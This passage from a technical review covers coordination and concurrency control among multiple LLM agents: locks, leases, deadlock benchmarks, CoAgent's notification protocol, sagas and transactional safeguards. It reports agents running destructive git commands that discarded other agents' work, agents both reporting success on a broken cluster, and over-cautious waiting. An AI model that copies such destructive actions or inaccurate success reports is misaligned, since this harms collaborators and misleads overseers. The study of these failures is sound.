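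However, teammates still have to mark their tasks as completed, and sometimes they don't, which leaves dependent tasks blocked. This is the same problem as the forgotten lock, and it occurs at the one step that still depends on the model. The documentation advises users to check whether the work is done, then either update the list themselves or have the lead remind the teammate. It also recommends starting with three to five teammates and giving each one different files.

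A common remedy for forgotten locks is a *lease*, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. If an agent crashes, its claim expires without any cleanup. But a model that reasons for several minutes could also lose its lease, fail to detect this, and then overwrite the work of the agent that took over the task. A *fencing token*, a number that increases with each new lease, prevents this because the system rejects any write that carries an old one.

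*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) combines both with a stricter form of claim. Before an agent starts, it declares which files or parts of files it will change. The software compares this declaration with those of the other agents and either lets the agent begin or makes it wait. An agent can also list changes it might need later. These reserve nothing until the agent attempts one, when the software checks again for conflicts.

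Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of coding tasks. With the strictest claims, all six pairs passed their tests, but only because the software ran the two tasks in each pair one after the other. Ordinary sequential work also ran every pair in order but passed four, which suggests that chance could explain much of the difference. With the more flexible claims, half of the pairs could start in parallel, and three of the six passed. Without any claims, two passed. Nikolaev considers the sample too small to compare the methods.

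### Large runs without locks on tasks

Some later projects avoided the problem by dividing the work before the agents saw it. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how 64 Claude agents helped translate Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript, into Rust. In an early attempt, several agents shared one working folder. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Another ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards such changes. Sumner banned these commands and later divided the agents among four copies of the repository.

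When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, an automated workflow sorted them by package and file and assigned them to the agents, which therefore did not have to claim tasks. The agents were not allowed to run the compiler themselves, so they all worked from the same list of errors. The project was well suited to this approach because the original program already existed and each file and error was a ready-made task.

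Dividing work by file is less effective when agents have to design the connections between files. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), agents that wrote separate files in parallel cost 60% more than a sequential run and raised the pass rate by only 3.2%. Files written at the same time often used different types for the data they were meant to exchange. The researchers got better results by giving closely connected files to the same agent.

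Cursor ran into a similar problem among its planners. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compares the system from the browser project with a new version. Both had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a set of hidden tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%.

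In a run with Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the engineers stopped it. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Planners in the old system had unknowingly duplicated each other's work, and the project ended up with three separate packages for SQL, a database query language. Planners now have to make sure that each design question is decided in only one part of the project, and they record their decisions in shared documents.

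Cursor also reversed its earlier view that workers could handle merge conflicts themselves, and a neutral agent now resolves them. The company built its own version control system, which can process about 1,000 commits per second. But the new Grok run made only about 1,000 commits in its first two hours, so better division of work probably mattered more than speed. This comparison is much stronger evidence than Cursor's earlier accounts, but the engineers changed so many things at once that it's unclear which changes helped.

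*GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses neither planners nor exclusive locks. All workers have the same role and choose their own tasks. Before editing, a worker announces what it intends to do and when it would give up. Others can read the announcement and look at the unfinished work, but nothing prevents them from attempting the same task.

The researchers tested this on fifty tasks in which agents had to reconstruct a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. About one in six workers withdrew after finding that equivalent work existed or was under way. This avoided duplicate results, but those workers had already used some computation. The teams scored 79.4% on average, compared with 65.1% for a single agent that the researchers repeatedly told to continue, using a similar amount of computation.

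Equal status does not always make agents timid, since workers in these runs kept adding new capabilities until the end. But only five worked at a time, far fewer than at Cursor. Each worker also built on whichever earlier version it chose, without changing that version for the others. Two workers that picked the same task therefore wasted some computation but could not overwrite each other's results.

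## Deadlock when agents reach for resources at the same time

The coding agents that claimed tasks with lock files needed only one lock at a time, but agents that need two at once can deadlock. Dijkstra (1971), in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, illustrated this with five philosophers at a table. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both the left fork and the right one to eat. Suppose each philosopher takes the left fork, takes the right fork, eats, and then puts both down. If all five get hungry at once, each takes the left fork and then waits forever for the right one, which a neighbour is holding.

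Dijkstra's solution uses a shared record of who is thinking, hungry or eating, which only one philosopher at a time can read or change. A hungry philosopher may eat only when neither neighbour is eating. This prevents deadlock, although two neighbours can still starve the philosopher between them.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that, without a central record, the philosophers can't guarantee that anyone eats if they are identical, start in the same state and follow a deterministic rule. If they take turns around the table, one small step each, they all do the same thing, such as reaching to the left, because they are all in the same state, and no two touch the same fork. After a full round they are all in the same state again. Either everyone eats or no one does, and neighbours can't eat together, so no one ever eats.

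In their remedy, a hungry philosopher flips a coin to choose a side, waits for that fork and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise, the philosopher puts the first fork back and flips again. The probability of a permanent deadlock is then zero, even if an adversary who knows all past coin flips decides who moves next.

Unlike these philosophers, copies of a language model usually have different names, and they sample their answers at random, so the impossibility proof does not apply to them. But they escape the deadlock only if they use these differences.

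### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seated several copies of one model around the table. At each timestep, an agent could grab its left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. After eating, it automatically released both forks and became hungry again. Agents saw only their own state and whether their two forks were free. In sequential mode, they acted one at a time and saw the effects of earlier moves. In simultaneous mode, they all decided from the same snapshot, and if two agents reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent got it.

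At the first timestep in simultaneous mode, each of the five agents sees two free forks. If they all grab the left one, they all succeed, because no two agents want the same fork, but each then finds its right fork taken. If just one agent reaches right instead, it competes with a neighbour for that fork and leaves its left fork on the table, so an agent could eat next.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari ended the episode and recorded a deadlock as soon as every agent was hungry and held exactly one fork, even though an agent could still have released its fork. By this definition, even Lehmann and Rabin's method would sometimes fail, because five coin flips all agree once in 16 tries on average, and the episode would then end before any agent could put a fork back.

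The table gives the share of episodes with five agents and no messages that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each episode lasted at most 30 timesteps. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok played 20 episodes in each mode, and the other models played 30.

| Model | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
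| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random actions | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

In simultaneous mode, no model had a lower deadlock rate than a program that acted at random, although the interval for GPT-5.2 overlaps with the program's. The models' reasoning led them to act too much alike. In one game with three copies of GPT-5.2, each agent decided to follow a "consistent order" and took its right fork first. A standard remedy for deadlock also uses a consistent order, but it ranks the forks themselves, and each agent takes the lower-ranked of its two forks first.

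Claude's 60% deadlock rate in sequential mode has a different cause. Its agents chose to wait in about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many episodes ran out of time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these episodes as deadlocks too, so the rate partly reflects excessive caution.

### How to break the symmetry

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst. All of these results are for simultaneous mode.

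| Change | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| One message with each action | 86.7% (70–95) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before each action | 5% (1–24) | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait now and then ("symmetry-breaking") | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
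| Prompt with an odd–even rule ("resource-ordering") | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% (4–26) | 1.11 |

Under the odd–even rule, agents with even numbers take the right fork first and agents with odd numbers take the left. Suppose the agents are numbered 0 to 4 and each one's right-hand neighbour has the next number. Agents 0 and 1 reach for the same fork, and 0 gets it. Agents 2 and 3 also compete, and 2 wins. Agent 4 takes a fork unopposed. Agents 1 and 3 are still waiting for their first forks, so 2 and 4 can pick up their second forks at the next timestep and eat.

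The number of meals was the same in all 20 episodes, so the agents were effectively running a fixed program. Meals were also shared less evenly than under any other change, probably because the same agents kept losing the contested forks.

Resource ordering usually means numbering the forks instead of the agents. Everyone takes the lower-numbered fork first, so an agent holding one fork only ever waits for a higher-numbered one. In a circle of waiting agents, the numbers would have to rise all the way around and still end where they started, which is impossible. Similarly, if agents always lock `main.py` before `utils.py`, they cannot each hold one file and wait for the other. But they have to know in advance which files they will need.

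Prompting agents to wait occasionally varies when they act instead of which side they choose. This prevented deadlock, but the agents ate slightly less often than the random program, which achieved 0.30 meals per timestep.

A single message did not help because each agent wrote it while choosing its action. By the time the neighbours read "I will take my left fork", all the forks might already be gone. The messages were also unreliable, since agents in an earlier set of tests with GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. Among the other models in the later tests, a single message raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25% to 65% and Llama 4's from 77% to 93%, but lowered Grok's from 70% to 60%.

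With three rounds, the agents talked before anyone acted, so they could notice that their plans were identical and change them. The improvement may therefore come more from the timing of the messages than from their number. Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test a single round before the action, which would have separated the effects of timing and number.

Letting agents remember the last three or five timesteps made no detectable difference. This is unsurprising because agents with similar memories still reason alike.

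A larger table makes deadlock less likely because more agents have to make the same choice. If each agent independently reaches left with probability *q*, all *n* do so with probability *qⁿ*. But this alone does not explain the drop from 90% to 10%. If every deadlock happened at the first timestep, a 90% rate with five agents implies that *q* is about 0.98, and ten agents would still deadlock 81% of the time. Either many deadlocks came later, after several chances to avoid them, or Gemini's agents behaved less uniformly at the larger table.

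### Does the protocol matter more than the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the deadlocks to the protocol, meaning the rules for when agents act and communicate, rather than to weak reasoning. The Gemini results partly support this, since its deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0% when only the prompt or the timing of messages changed. But they tested these changes only on Gemini, and 20 episodes without a deadlock are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Deadlock rates also differed greatly between models under the default protocol, and the intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini do not overlap.

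*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, a follow-up by Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) to their earlier study, is further evidence that the model matters. They gave newer models identical prompts and let five agents take turns in a shuffled order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.4 in 53% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B in 87%. Agents could deadlock even when taking turns because each saw only its own two forks, so the last to move could not tell that the other four already held one each.

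The follow-up also shows why deadlock rates should be read alongside meal counts. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes, but its agents never ate. They still scored 0.83, more than Gemini or GPT-5.4, because the scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. Another model scored a perfect 1.0 because the software could not read any of its commands, so its agents did nothing. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on this score, it ate even less and deadlocked about as often as before.

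A different puzzle, from *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), suggests how the protocol and the model interact. A ring of 3, 5 or 11 agents each choose one of two colours, trying to differ from both neighbours. If they all start with the same colour and all switch, they match again, and this can repeat forever, which is a livelock. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 wrote themselves notes to keep their colour for a turn and see whether their neighbours changed. The GPT-4.1 models and o3-mini never escaped the loop on their own.

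When Parsaee and colleagues gave o3's notes to o3-mini, it escaped the deadlock in two of three trials. In another small test, GPT-5.1 came up with its own tie-breaking rule, in which the agent with the lowest number switches and the others stay. Discovering such a rule seems to require a more capable model than following one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, followed the odd–even rule perfectly but rarely escaped without help.

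### When copies have to differ

Names and randomness are of limited use unless agents know what to do with them. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Qwen3.5 ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. In some episodes, an agent could collect a target only if the other chose a different one. With sampling randomness turned off, the agents never completed such an episode, whether or not one was labelled Leader and the other Follower.

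Randomness helps agents choose different targets, but only up to a limit. If both agents choose from *K* targets with the same probabilities *p₁*, …, *p_K*, they collide with probability Σ*p_k*², which is at least 1/*K*. With eight targets, they choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. Each time they do, two targets are removed, so the chance of collecting all eight in the minimum of four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. These bounds apply to any model at any level of randomness, as long as the two agents choose with the same probabilities.

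Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised the success rate over the full ten steps from 41% to 73%. But the predictions were right only about 30% of the time, because each agent was predicting a copy of itself that was also trying to avoid the other's choice. In other episodes, where both agents had to choose the same target, prediction lowered the success rate from 97% to 87%. The prediction prompt in DPBench worked better, perhaps because it also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at the same time.

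In the best method, each agent worked out a division of labour for the whole team and then took the part that matched its label. For example, the Leader might take the first target on the list and the Follower the second. Agents with these instructions succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. They only had to agree on one plan that gave them different parts, rather than come up with different answers.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play single-move games without exchanging messages. Most models did well when both players gained from choosing the same action, but several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did far better in those games, although the researchers could not rule out that differences in how the providers run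 these models contributed.

Coordination without negotiation is called tacit coordination. It often depends on a *focal point*, an option that stands out so clearly that everyone expects the others to choose it. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that different options may stand out to models and people, so they could fail to coordinate when they communicate little.

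### Naming a winner

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, two to six robots had to reach separate goals on a simulated grid, and they too made different choices by agreeing on one answer. When several wanted the same goal, each robot asked its own copy of the model which robot should have it. The copies could all give the same answer to that question without conflict, whereas they might all have said yes to "Should I take it?" If the robots disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

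In tests covering 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time. Gemma 4 12B reached 99.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 60.6%. The conditions were favourable because every robot had the same map and table of distances, whereas the philosophers saw only their own forks.

The researchers compared this with a fixed rule that always gives the contested goal to the lowest-numbered robot. The rule guarantees agreement but ignores distance. In their example, robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. The rule sends robot 1 to G, so robot 2 needs eight steps to reach H. If both robots name robot 2 as the winner instead, robot 2 goes to G, robot 1 goes to H, and the team finishes in five steps.

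Starting from the same rankings of goals, all seven models finished sooner on average than the lowest-number rule, by 0.3 to 2.8 steps. Even Llama 3.1 8B did so, despite frequent disagreements. But the rule is a weak baseline, because the robots already knew all the distances and a short program could have picked the better winner every time. The study did not include such a program.

Robots running the same model could also agree with each other and still do poorly because of their earlier choices. Teams running Qwen2.5-VL agreed in 95.9% of conflicts, nearly as often as teams running the smaller Gemma 4 model, but needed 15.4 steps on average instead of 13.7. They had ranked the goals badly to begin with and ran into 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as teams running either Gemma 4 model.

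## Two agents changing one live system: locks, restarts and notifications

Agents that operate a running computer system can rarely undo an action as cleanly as a dining philosopher puts back a fork, because their commands take effect at once and other programs may already be reacting to them. Lyu and colleagues studied this problem on Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a cluster of machines. In one test run, two agents each did their own job correctly but still left the cluster in a wrong state.

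In Kubernetes, an *image* is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. A *deployment* is a standing instruction to keep a certain number of copies of an image running. A *canary* is an extra deployment that receives a small share of the real traffic, so engineers can test a release before all users get it.

A faulty update had left three services on the wrong image, including one called `geo`. The repair agent had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Meanwhile, the canary agent had to look up which image `geo` was using and create a canary deployment for `geo` with the same image.

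The repair agent listed the deployments before the canary existed and found the three wrong ones. The canary agent then copied `geo`'s image, which was still wrong, and the repair agent fixed the three services afterwards. The repair agent's final check showed the new canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. Both agents reported success. The canary raised no alarm because it was set to run zero copies until the next release, when it would have sent real users to the bad image.

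If the repair agent had gone first, the canary would have copied the repaired image. If the canary agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four wrong deployments instead of three. Database researchers detect such cases by drawing an arrow from one transaction to another whenever the first must come earlier in any equivalent serial order. The repair agent's list did not include the canary, so the repair agent must come before the canary agent. But the canary agent read the image before the repair, so the canary agent must also come before the repair agent. The arrows form a cycle, so the run is not serializable.

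The safeguards that coding teams use would not have helped. The two agents never wrote to the same deployment, so assigning each agent its own objects would have made no difference. They also couldn't work on separate copies and merge them later, as they could with git, because there was only one live cluster.

### The same tasks under five protocols

Lyu and colleagues replayed the two tasks under five protocols.

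| Protocol | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent's notifications | 32.8 s | Correct |

With two-phase locking, each agent took a shared lock on everything it read and an exclusive lock on everything it changed, and held them all until it finished. Both agents began by reading widely, and after about 16 seconds they deadlocked. The canary agent needed an exclusive lock to create its deployment, but the repair agent had locked the whole list of deployments for reading. The repair agent needed an exclusive lock on `geo`, which the canary agent had locked for reading.

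A deadlock detector chose the canary agent as the victim, undid its work and released its locks. When the canary agent restarted, the repair agent's exclusive lock immediately blocked it again until the repair was finished. The canary agent spent about 21 seconds waiting and did all its work twice. The agents could not have avoided the deadlock by taking locks in a fixed order, because the repair agent only found out during its task what it had to change.

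With optimistic concurrency control, neither agent waited. But the canary agent had begun by looking over the whole cluster, so each of the three repairs changed something it had read. The repair agent finished first, and the canary agent then failed validation and lost about 32 seconds of work. The rejection did not include what had changed, so the canary agent had to repeat everything. The paper's general description of this protocol is that it aborts an agent at the first conflict, but in this replay the canary agent ran to the end before it was rejected. Aborting it earlier would have saved some of the lost time.

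CoAgent let both agents run as if there were no coordination. The repair to `geo` took effect 15.7 seconds into the run, and CoAgent then notified the canary agent of the deployment's name and new image. The canary agent reread `geo`, concluded that only the canary's image was affected, and corrected it with a single command. The rest of its work remained valid. It finished the correction 6.4 seconds after the repair, whereas the restart under optimistic control took about 29 seconds. The run used 1.2 times as many tokens as the serial one.

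### A fixed rank for each agent

The protocol behind these notifications is MTPO (Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order). Before the agents start, the software numbers them, and the final result must match what they would have produced by running one after another in that order. In the canary example, the repair agent is number 1 and the canary agent is number 2.

When an agent reads something, it should see the changes made by lower-numbered agents but not those made by higher-numbered ones. The repair agent would not see the canary, even if it listed the deployments after the canary existed. For files, the software can keep old versions and answer from those. For a list of running programs, it can save a copy of the list after each change and return an old copy. Some queries only work on the live system. For those, the software temporarily undoes the changes of higher-numbered agents, runs the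 query, and notifies the agents whose changes it undid. Undoing the changes could disrupt a service that people are using.

Changes take effect immediately, so they can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a service has three running copies. Agent 2 adds two, making five, and then agent 1 sets the number to ten. Agent 1's change was meant to come first, so the result should be twelve. The software undoes agent 2's change, sets the number to ten, and adds two again. If agent 2 had instead set the number to six, agent 1's late change would not affect the result, so the software would record it and leave the number at six.

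This only works if every change has an undo prepared in advance. CoAgent keeps the information needed for the undo until the agent commits, after which the agent's changes are final. If a tool has no undo, CoAgent does not run it until all agents with lower numbers have committed.

Reordering changes does not correct an agent's outdated information, so the software also sends notifications. When an agent changes something that a higher-numbered agent has already read, the software adds a message to the higher-numbered agent's context before its next step. If that agent had already finished, it starts working again. Notifications never go from a higher-numbered agent to a lower-numbered one.

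The halving tasks show why this matters. One agent sets x to half of y, and the other sets y to half of x. Once both numbers have gone from 8 to 4, notifications in both directions would keep the agents halving without end. Suppose the x agent is number 1 under MTPO. It keeps x at 4 because it is not supposed to see any change to y. The y agent learns that x is now 4 and sets y to 2. The result, x = 4 and y = 2, is the same as if the x agent had gone first.

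The same reasoning extends to larger teams. Agent 1 never receives a notification, so it finishes its task. Agent 2 then has only a limited number of changes to react to, and once it has dealt with them, so does agent 3. The agents therefore can't keep correcting each other forever, as long as each can finish its own task.

### What the serializability proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that a run under MTPO is serializable if the agents meet three conditions:

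- An agent that runs alone, from a suitable starting state, completes its task. The tasks must also make sense in any order.
- An agent acts only through registered tools, reads and changes only what those tools declare, and deals with each notification before its next action.
- A notified agent correctly judges whether the change matters to its plan, and redoes exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

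The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one in which every read and write happens at its proper place in the order. Both runs end in the same state because the software has undone and reordered any changes that arrived too early. The agents also make the same decisions in both, because an agent that repairs its plan correctly ends up with the plan it would have made if it had first read the right value. In the imaginary run, all the arrows between agents point from lower numbers to higher ones, so they can't form a cycle and the run is equivalent to a serial one.

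The last condition is important because the guarantee fails whenever a model misjudges a notification. The proof also applies only once all agents have finished and no notification is outstanding. Before that, the system can be in a state that no serial order would allow. Even in the successful run, the canary had the wrong image for a while, which was harmless only because the canary was not yet receiving traffic.

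### Results on ten pairs of tasks

The canary example was one of ten test cases. Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, a set of repair tasks on a live cluster. The tasks in these benchmarks never conflict, so the researchers paired each one with a second task they wrote to create a typical conflict. They ran each pair ten times under each protocol, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model.

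Without coordination, the agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as in the serial runs, but only 13% of the results were correct. Two-phase locking and optimistic control gave far more correct results but little or no speedup. With locking, the agents were 1.04 times as fast as in the serial runs and had 0.81 deadlocks per trial. With optimistic control, they were 0.93 times as fast, used 1.83 times as many tokens and had 0.95 aborts per trial.

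CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as the serial runs and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Its results were correct about 5% less often, because in five of the hundred trials an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. With so few trials, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes.

All these tests used two agents, so at most one had to respond to notifications. Errors could add up quickly in larger teams. Five agents form ten pairs, and if every pair conflicted and each conflict had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, only about 60% of runs would end correctly. Real teams would probably have fewer conflicts, but nobody has yet tested MTPO on them.

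The choice of tasks also favoured CoAgent over optimistic control, which works best when conflicts are rare. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) found much lower costs for optimistic control in 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It usually cost about as much as no coordination, although a closer analysis found that it used roughly 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude. Khan's agents shared a simple memory rather than a live cluster, so restarting was easier. An ordinary validation check may be enough for agents that rarely conflict.

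### Checking conditions instead of asking the model

Software can sometimes decide whether a change matters without relying on a model. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of check. Suppose an agent is about to release a dataset that has passed validation, but another program first either adds a harmless audit note or marks the validation as failed. A version check blocks the release in both cases because the record has changed. A condition check tests only the facts that make the release safe, so it allows the release after the audit note and blocks it after the failed validation.

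In tests on a PostgreSQL database, the version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes, while the condition check blocked none. Both blocked all the dangerous changes that the researchers had planned for. But the researchers also tried five dangers that the written conditions did not cover, such as a manager's expired approval, and the condition check missed all five every time.

A condition check on the canary agent's command would not have prevented the failure, because the canary's image matched `geo`'s when the agent created it. The mismatch arose only when the repair agent later changed `geo`. A check on the repair agent could have worked, such as a rule that it may not finish while any deployment still uses the bad image, but somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

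Zheng and colleagues also tested whether explaining a rejection helps, a question Yang and colleagues had raised about database-style controls. Zheng's team blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small open-weight models tried again.

| What the agent learned after the rejection | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
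| The version had changed, plus the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, plus the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

This suggests that optimistic control in the canary example might have done better with a more informative rejection. The canary agent would still have had to restart, but it could have gone straight to `geo`'s new image. The results also support CoAgent's practice of including the new value in each notification.

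### Declaring what a tool reads and changes

CoAgent can notify the right agents only if it can determine what each command reads and changes. This is hard to work out from the command alone, especially a shell command, which can do almost anything. Sun, Wang and Li point out in *Agentic Transaction* (2026) that agents also discover what they need as they work, so software often can't identify conflicts in advance.

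Lyu and colleagues therefore have a separate agent, the ToolSmith, write the tools. It can inspect the cluster but not change it. When a working agent needs a command that no tool covers, the ToolSmith writes a new tool, declares what the tool reads and changes, and adds an undo step. It built 25 tools over 71 repair tasks, half of them during the first 13. All 12 tools that changed the cluster had a working undo.

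Agents with these tools solved 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used the shell directly. They also took 20% less time and cost 14% less. Much of this benefit was unrelated to concurrency. For example, a tool that lists each service's ports reminds an agent to compare them. The experiment ran the tasks one at a time, so it did not test whether the ToolSmith's declarations were complete enough to catch conflicts between agents.

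Incomplete declarations are a serious risk because an agent may never be notified of a change that invalidates its work. Declaring too much is safer, but it causes unnecessary notifications, and each one gives the model another chance to misjudge.

### Undoing bookings and holding back emails

Undo actions of this kind go back to *sagas*, a method Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for long database transactions. A saga divides a transaction into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each a compensation C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order.

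*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to teams of language-model agents. In its example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If they can't book a hotel in Cologne, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, then replans the affected part of the trip. Separate agents with very short contexts check each step, since an agent with a long history may overlook its own mistakes.

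The tests, run in March 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, used planning problems rather than real bookings. In one, a traffic accident at one o'clock disrupted the journey to a wedding. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leaving for the airport at about that time, although under the original schedule he had already arrived there by 12:40. SagaLLM is designed to prevent this by keeping a permanent record of completed actions. However, Chang and Geng describe individual plans and do not report success rates. Their tests also provide little evidence about conflicts between agents. A saga lets other agents see each booking before the whole trip is confirmed, so a second agent could rely on a flight that the first is about to cancel.

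Compensation cannot recall an email that has already been sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts actions by whether the system can undo or delay them. The system makes a hotel reservation immediately because it can cancel it later, perhaps for a fee. It can buffer changes to local files, and it holds back emails and payments until the whole transaction is ready to commit.

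To decide when a transaction can commit, Atomix first closes the list of everything the transaction has read and changed. It then checks that no earlier transaction can still affect anything on the list. Transactions are numbered, and each resource has a marker that advances as earlier transactions on it finish. If transaction 7 involves a flight and a hotel, it can commit only when the markers for both have reached 7, meaning all lower-numbered transactions on them are complete. If something the transaction read has since changed, it has to start again.

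The researchers tried to send 500 emails from transactions that later failed or became invalid. The table shows how many went out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |

Two other methods also sent no emails by mistake but required more code for each tool. Atomix's advantage was smaller in a test that combined faults, conflicts and emails. At a low fault rate, it completed 84% of runs without an error, compared with 82% for optimistic control, and the difference was not significant.

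Atomix also offers evidence about how much work a lock has to cover. In simulated runs with four agents and conflicting requests, locks that lasted for a single tool call allowed 4.9 violations per run, about as many as no coordination. An agent would read an order, release the lock, plan, and then change the order using outdated information. Locking the whole workflow prevented the violations but made agents wait, even when they were working on different orders. Atomix avoided both problems, but its transactions usually cover one phase of an agent's work, and Lyu and colleagues note that it does not track facts an agent remembers from earlier phases.

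Neither CoAgent nor Atomix can guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If a transaction sends a payment but the follow-up email fails, Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix can only retry and then report the problem to a person. Under CoAgent's rule for irreversible actions, an agent with a high number may also have to wait for every agent ahead of it before it can send an email. Giving that agent a lower number would avoid the wait, but CoAgent fixes the order before anyone knows which agents will need to take irreversible actions.

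Most agent systems offer much less protection. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and rollback of external effects such as payments as even rarer. People also usually cannot inspect an undo plan until after the action. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps in advance so that someone can check them before approving the action.

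### Checking evidence, policy and authority

An agent may also rely on facts outside the system it is changing. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders supplies. It reads the stock level from a database, looks up the supplier's safety certificate, applies a spending policy, and checks that a manager has approved the order. While the agent is reasoning, the certificate may be revoked, the policy may change, or the manager may withdraw approval. The database would not detect these changes, because it protects only its own records.

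*Cognitive serializability*, a proposed standard, requires everything the agent relied on to be still valid at one common moment when the change commits. Until the commit is complete, the system must prevent relevant changes or obtain a binding guarantee from whoever controls them that they won't happen. Checking each item shortly beforehand is not enough, because one could change while the system checks the next. The agent also must not record "order placed" as a fact until it has a receipt from the database.

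A weaker version lets an order go ahead after some inputs have changed if the order still satisfies a rule based on their current values. When 20% of transactions had a changed input, the strict version committed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker one committed 92.8%. The checks added about three milliseconds to each commit, which is negligible compared with the time model reasoning takes.

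He and Yu report that both versions handled all 28 test scenarios correctly, but one result looks wrong. The weaker version approved an order of 60 when existing commitments had risen to 45 and the limit had fallen to 80. The paper justifies this by stating that 60 + 45 is at most 80, although the sum is 105. Either the paper describes the test incorrectly or the system approved an order it should have rejected.

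Like CoAgent, He and Yu's method depends on complete declarations. If the system fails to record that the agent relied on a certificate, it won't check whether the certificate is still valid. They intend the method for important actions where an unjustified change would be worse than a delay.

### How common are these conflicts?

Yang and colleagues argue that developers of agent teams should prioritise concurrency control. They describe four hazards: stale reads, lost updates, corrections that arrive too late, and mismatches between messages and actions. A mismatch can occur in a game such as Minecraft when one agent acts on a message about the world after another has changed what it describes. The canary failure consisted of two stale reads, the repair agent's list and the canary agent's image.

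Yang and colleagues support their case with earlier studies. In one, coding agents scored 63.3% when they worked in separate copies of a repository, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for agents sharing a workspace. Another study attributed 37.2% of failures to agents that submitted their answers too early and 29.9% to agents that failed to reach consensus. Yang and colleagues count both as concurrency problems, but an agent could also submit too early because it wrongly judged its work complete.

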